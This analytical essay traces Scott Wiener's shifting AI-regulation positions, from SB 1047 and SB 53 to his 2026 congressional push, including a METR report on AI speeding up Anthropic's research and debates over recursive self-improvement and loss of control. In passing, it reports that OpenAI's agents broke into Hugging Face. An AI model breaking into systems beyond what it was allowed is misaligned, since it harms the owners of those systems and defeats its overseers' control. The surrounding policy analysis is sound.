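Between 2024 and 2025, Wiener's bills changed much more than his views did. He gave up liability, audits and a shutdown requirement mainly because he could not get them into law, and by November 2026 he was asking for audits and a shutdown requirement again. His view of the danger changed later. In May 2026 he still mainly wanted companies to test their models and be honest about the results, but by the end of the year he wanted to slow the companies down.

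| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over harm caused by a violation | Dropped from the bill | Steep fines for breaking safety standards, but no new liability for harm |
| Audits | Outside audit every year | In the July bill, gone by September | Independent checks on every large developer |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the copies they control | No requirement | A kill switch, and courts able to halt development |
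| Federal action | Little confidence in Congress | A good federal law would be ideal, but unlikely | Congress should act within 100 days |
| Size of the danger | Serious, but manageable with testing | Much the same | Urgent enough to limit AI development itself |

### Liability, audits and shutdown

In February 2024 Wiener told Semafor that if a model did something terrible, people might already have remedies under common law, the law that judges build up case by case. He wanted to leave those remedies in place and tell developers what they had to do to find and reduce the risks, so liability was a way to enforce safety testing rather than the purpose of the bill.

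He described SB 1047 in much the same way to Frazier and colleagues in October 2025, when he said that a liability law "didn't fly". In the same interview, he said that private rights of action, which let injured people sue under a statute, are very hard to get through the California legislature, and that laws without them are a little harder to enforce. The obstacle he described was getting votes, and he did not say that liability was a bad idea or that anyone had talked him out of it. But he has not revived the idea. In *Tech Policy*, his campaign promised fines for labs that break safety standards and did not mention new liability for harm. He may have decided that fines would achieve the same thing with less opposition.

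At a conference in Washington on February 9, 2026, less than five months after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. This was a forecast rather than a demand, but it makes sense only if he thought the main obstacle was Newsom, whose last term ends in January 2027. In his platform in May, which Mission Local (2026) was the first to report, Wiener called for independent third parties to check whether developers met minimum safety standards.

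"Shutdown" has meant two things in his proposals. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to switch off the model copies they controlled. The May platform would let a court stop a lab's development work if the lab repeatedly and willfully broke the standards. In November he also backed a kill switch, which is closer to the SB 1047 requirement. He had told Frazier and colleagues that he narrowed the original shutdown duty after complaints from open-source developers, but he never called it a mistake.

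### Whether the working group persuaded him

One can reasonably argue that Newsom's experts changed Wiener's mind. He called their recommendations "really solid" and adopted many of them, although by his own count two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047. His view of the veto also softened. In September 2024 he called part of Newsom's reasoning absurd, but by December he told Fast Company (*If Congress won’t regulate AI, Scott Wiener believes California must*) that the veto message encouraged him, because Newsom had agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. In February 2026 he was still praising SB 53 for relying on transparency without holding back innovation, but that is weak evidence because legislators usually praise their own laws.

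It is more likely that Wiener adapted his bills to get them passed than that he changed his views. He began SB 53 with the parts of SB 1047 that he considered least controversial, as a legislator would if he were thinking about what could pass. The working group had emphasized independent evaluation, yet he gave up the audits when opponents objected. If the group's advice had been his main reason for the new approach, the audits should have been among the last provisions he dropped.

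Wiener probably thought all along that disclosure alone was too weak. The strongest evidence is the timing of his platform. By May 2026 he was telling voters that "transparency is not enough", before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before METR reported on Anthropic in November, so neither event can explain his position. SB 53's performance can't explain it either. In February he had said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in effect for a month, and the law's first serious test did not come until the summer.

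Wiener has taken roughly the same position on AI both when it hurt him politically and when it helped, except in 2025, when he needed Newsom's signature. He published the platform shortly before the June primary, in a race where his two main rivals also wanted AI regulated. One of them, Saikat Chakrabarti, wanted a federal agency that would license AI labs to train their models. Wiener may therefore have adapted to voters in 2026 as he had adapted to Newsom in 2025. But he had also asked for safety standards and outside checks in 2024, when doing so lost him supporters in the industry.

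The working group may still have persuaded him of the narrower point that a disclosure law was worth passing on its own. His platform builds on that law with a requirement that SB 1047 did not have. Labs would have to publish their complete "model specs", documents that explain how a company has trained a model to behave, and federal regulators could read anything the company blacked out.

Wiener's bills followed the political mood more closely than he suggested in October 2025, when he said that legislators have to make the right policy wherever the political pendulum is "at a moment in time".

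### How his view of the danger changed

For most of the period, Wiener talked about AI as a technology that ordinary regulation could make safe. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, he told KQED that innovation and safety "complement each other". In October 2025, Rozenshtein suggested that Wiener belonged to the AI safety movement, broadly defined. Wiener replied that most people fall between those who want AI to move as fast as possible and those who "don't want to see anything happen". Asked about 2026, he said he had no specific plans for another AI bill.

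In February 2026 Wiener told the Washington conference that AI could enrich a few people while others were "eating cat food in the gutter". His May platform gave more space to jobs, taxes, electricity bills and deepfakes than to catastrophes. The catastrophes it listed were the familiar ones, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and it did not mention recursive self-improvement.

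Wiener had known about the more extreme fears from the beginning. According to Mission Local, some of the people he met in 2023 thought AI models might go rogue and seize control of infrastructure. But in August 2024 he told Lofgren that SB 1047 was not about "Terminator" scenarios, and he defended it mainly with examples of people misusing AI.

By the end of 2026, loss of control had become his main argument. MIT Technology Review interviewed him hours after news organizations called his race for Congress, and published the interview on November 9. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he repeatedly brought up recursive self-improvement, said "We need to slow this down", and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster". At an Axios event on December 3, he went further, calling self-improving AI "the definition of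 loss of control" and saying there was no time to "take a year or two to figure it out" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

Wiener's language became stronger, and the remedy he proposed changed too. SB 1047 would have made each developer decide whether its own model was too dangerous to release, and the bill's first version would have stopped some training runs from starting. In December Wiener asked Congress to limit a whole kind of research at every company, regardless of how each company judged its own models.

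### The METR report

Wiener told MIT Technology Review that a report published the day before was "very concerning". The report came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic had invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided data on training and computation, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

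METR's main evidence was a series of test scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Since October 2025, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The calculation included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

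METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez wrote that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic had gone from one unit of progress a year to two, AI supplied about 0.8 of the extra unit, and the company would have made about 1.2 units without it.

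METR attached serious cautions to these numbers:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- Employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.
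- METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Wiener's May platform would not necessarily have given regulators these details, since the power it proposes to read redacted material applies to model specs. But the case shows why he wants a regulator to see more than the public can.

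Whether the report shows recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Newsroom America describes it as AI "meaningfully" contributing to its own advancement, and METR clearly found that. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention. METR's findings don't meet this definition, because it said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, and people at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants. Wiener's phrase about loss of control fits only the stricter definition.

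His worry does not depend entirely on that distinction. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check whether a model is safe before they use it. Anthropic had planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the report that it had, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The post adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

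METR has fairly good evidence about the past year but much weaker evidence about the next one. Wiener's claim that AI is speeding up AI research is well supported. When he says that time is running out, he is making a forecast, as he did about biological weapons in 2024, but this time he can point to a measured trend at a leading lab.

### What he wants Congress to do

In November, Wiener backed a strong federal AI regulator and cited a bill by Ro Khanna as an example. Two years earlier, Khanna had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Wiener also supported whistleblower protections and requirements for testing, auditing and a kill switch. Most of these are measures he proposed for California in 2024, now at the national level.

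The December proposals were new. He called for a block on recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails are in place, "if ever". He also wanted Congress to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and said they should use their computing power mainly for consumer applications and safety research.

A law against recursive self-improvement would have to define the term, and both of the usual definitions cause problems. Defining it as any AI that helps build better AI would forbid engineers from using a model to write code, which they already do every day. A narrower definition would cover only AI that builds its successor without people. No company is known to have done this, and a regulator would have to identify when the AI went from helping people to working without them. Wiener would probably have to choose something in between, such as a limit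 on how much of the work AI may do unsupervised.

The compute cap is easier to write down. Unlike the thresholds in his California bills, it would limit how much computation a company could use to make better models. A cap on training alone would miss much of what METR described, because faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Wiener's cap also covers research and development, where the AI assistants work. But companies can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to run experiments, so inspectors would have to see inside the data centers. In Lotz's report, Wiener gives no figure for the cap and does not say who would enforce it.

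He cited Nvidia as a reason not to let technology companies decide these things alone. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, lawmakers had that week questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which they feared could have helped advanced chips reach Beijing. That concern is a reason to watch chip exports more closely, but it is little evidence of whether AI research is moving too fast.

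Even so, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted stricter rules than Wiener did. He proposed to make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, to ban superintelligence permanently, and to imprison executives who broke the law, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Wiener's "if ever" leaves room for a permanent ban without committing him to one. In the spring, Wiener had also opposed the moratorium on new data centers that Sanders wanted. His opposition is compatible with his cap, under which companies could keep building data centers as long as they did not use them mainly to develop stronger models.

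Wiener's chances of passing AI legislation in Congress are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January, and he wants a seat on a select committee on AI if they create one. But President Trump has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax", and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Wiener described himself as only "cautiously optimistic". He also considers cooperation with China essential and sees the lack of it as a major obstacle, according to Entrevue's *A New Face in US Congress to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, adds that a first-term member isn't guaranteed much influence over AI law.

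### Preemption, and SB 53 as a national standard

In February 2026 Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, and in November he opposed broad federal preemption of state AI laws. These positions are compatible if the federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further, though national standards often replace state rules. Nearly everything he has said is consistent with wanting a federal minimum.

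His February remark was partly a reply to Trump, who had signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging states from regulating AI. Wiener called it "absurd" and "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing either. He cited SB 53 as proof that a workable law existed. By May he wanted federal disclosure rules to build on it.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in October 2025 that his main fear was that Congress might pass a "watered-down ineffective law" and use it to cancel stronger state laws, leaving the public worse off. He wanted states to coordinate their laws, and said it would be arrogant to expect them all to copy California.

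Frazier also asked how Wiener could defend a California law with national effects while objecting when other states tried to apply their abortion laws beyond their borders. Wiener answered that imprisoning somebody in another state for helping with an abortion is very different from setting rules for companies that do business in California. He added that protecting the public from a chemical weapon is good and imprisoning people for helping with reproductive care is bad. Other states could accept the first answer as a principle, but not the second, because a Texas legislator would also say that his own law is good.

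Wiener accepts some preemption, since SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk. He objects to "broad" preemption, so he could still support a deal in which Congress passes strict rules and takes over some narrow questions from the states. In November he defended state laws by calling the states laboratories, but he has not said which questions he would leave to Congress. He may have to if the new majority writes a serious law and the companies ask for preemption in return.

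### The race for Pelosi's seat and the AI money

Wiener had promised to run for Congress only if Pelosi decided not to seek reelection, but he started his campaign in October 2025, a month before she announced her retirement. In May 2026 she endorsed Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Chakrabarti lost in the June primary, leaving Wiener and Chan in the race.

In August, Wiener's campaign launched an AI chatbot that parodied Chan. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reports that Pelosi and other Democratic women called it a "gross misuse of technology" that attacked a woman of color, and that Wiener apologized and took it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026) treated the episode as part of a wider rush by candidates of both parties to use generative AI. The chatbot was still an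 awkward mistake for Wiener, whose platform promised rules against political deepfakes.

Chan conceded when about 57 percent of the vote had been counted and Wiener led 55 percent to 44. She expected the margin to narrow significantly.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, put more than $3 million behind Wiener's campaign. Newsroom America calls this a contribution, but federal law caps direct gifts to candidates at a few thousand dollars, so it was almost certainly outside spending. Opponents said the money showed he was too close to the technology industry. According to Entrevue, Wiener called the attacks cynical and said he had earned the group's support by getting AI rules into law before any other American legislator.

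The order of events supports Wiener. He introduced SB 1047 more than two years before the election, and Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign it. Since winning, he has used a report about Anthropic to argue for a cap that would restrict the company's research. But Anthropic's interests and his views overlap. The company supported SB 53, which required little new work from it, and Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A lab willing to accept rules also gains if they bind its competitors.

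None of this rules out a subtler influence on whose calls he returns or which amendments he accepts. But Wiener has not moved toward Anthropic's position on the points they disagreed about in 2024. Anthropic objected then to binding state rules for auditors and to lawsuits before any harm had occurred. Wiener still wants mandatory outside checks, and he would now let courts stop a lab's development work for repeated violations, even if no one has been hurt.
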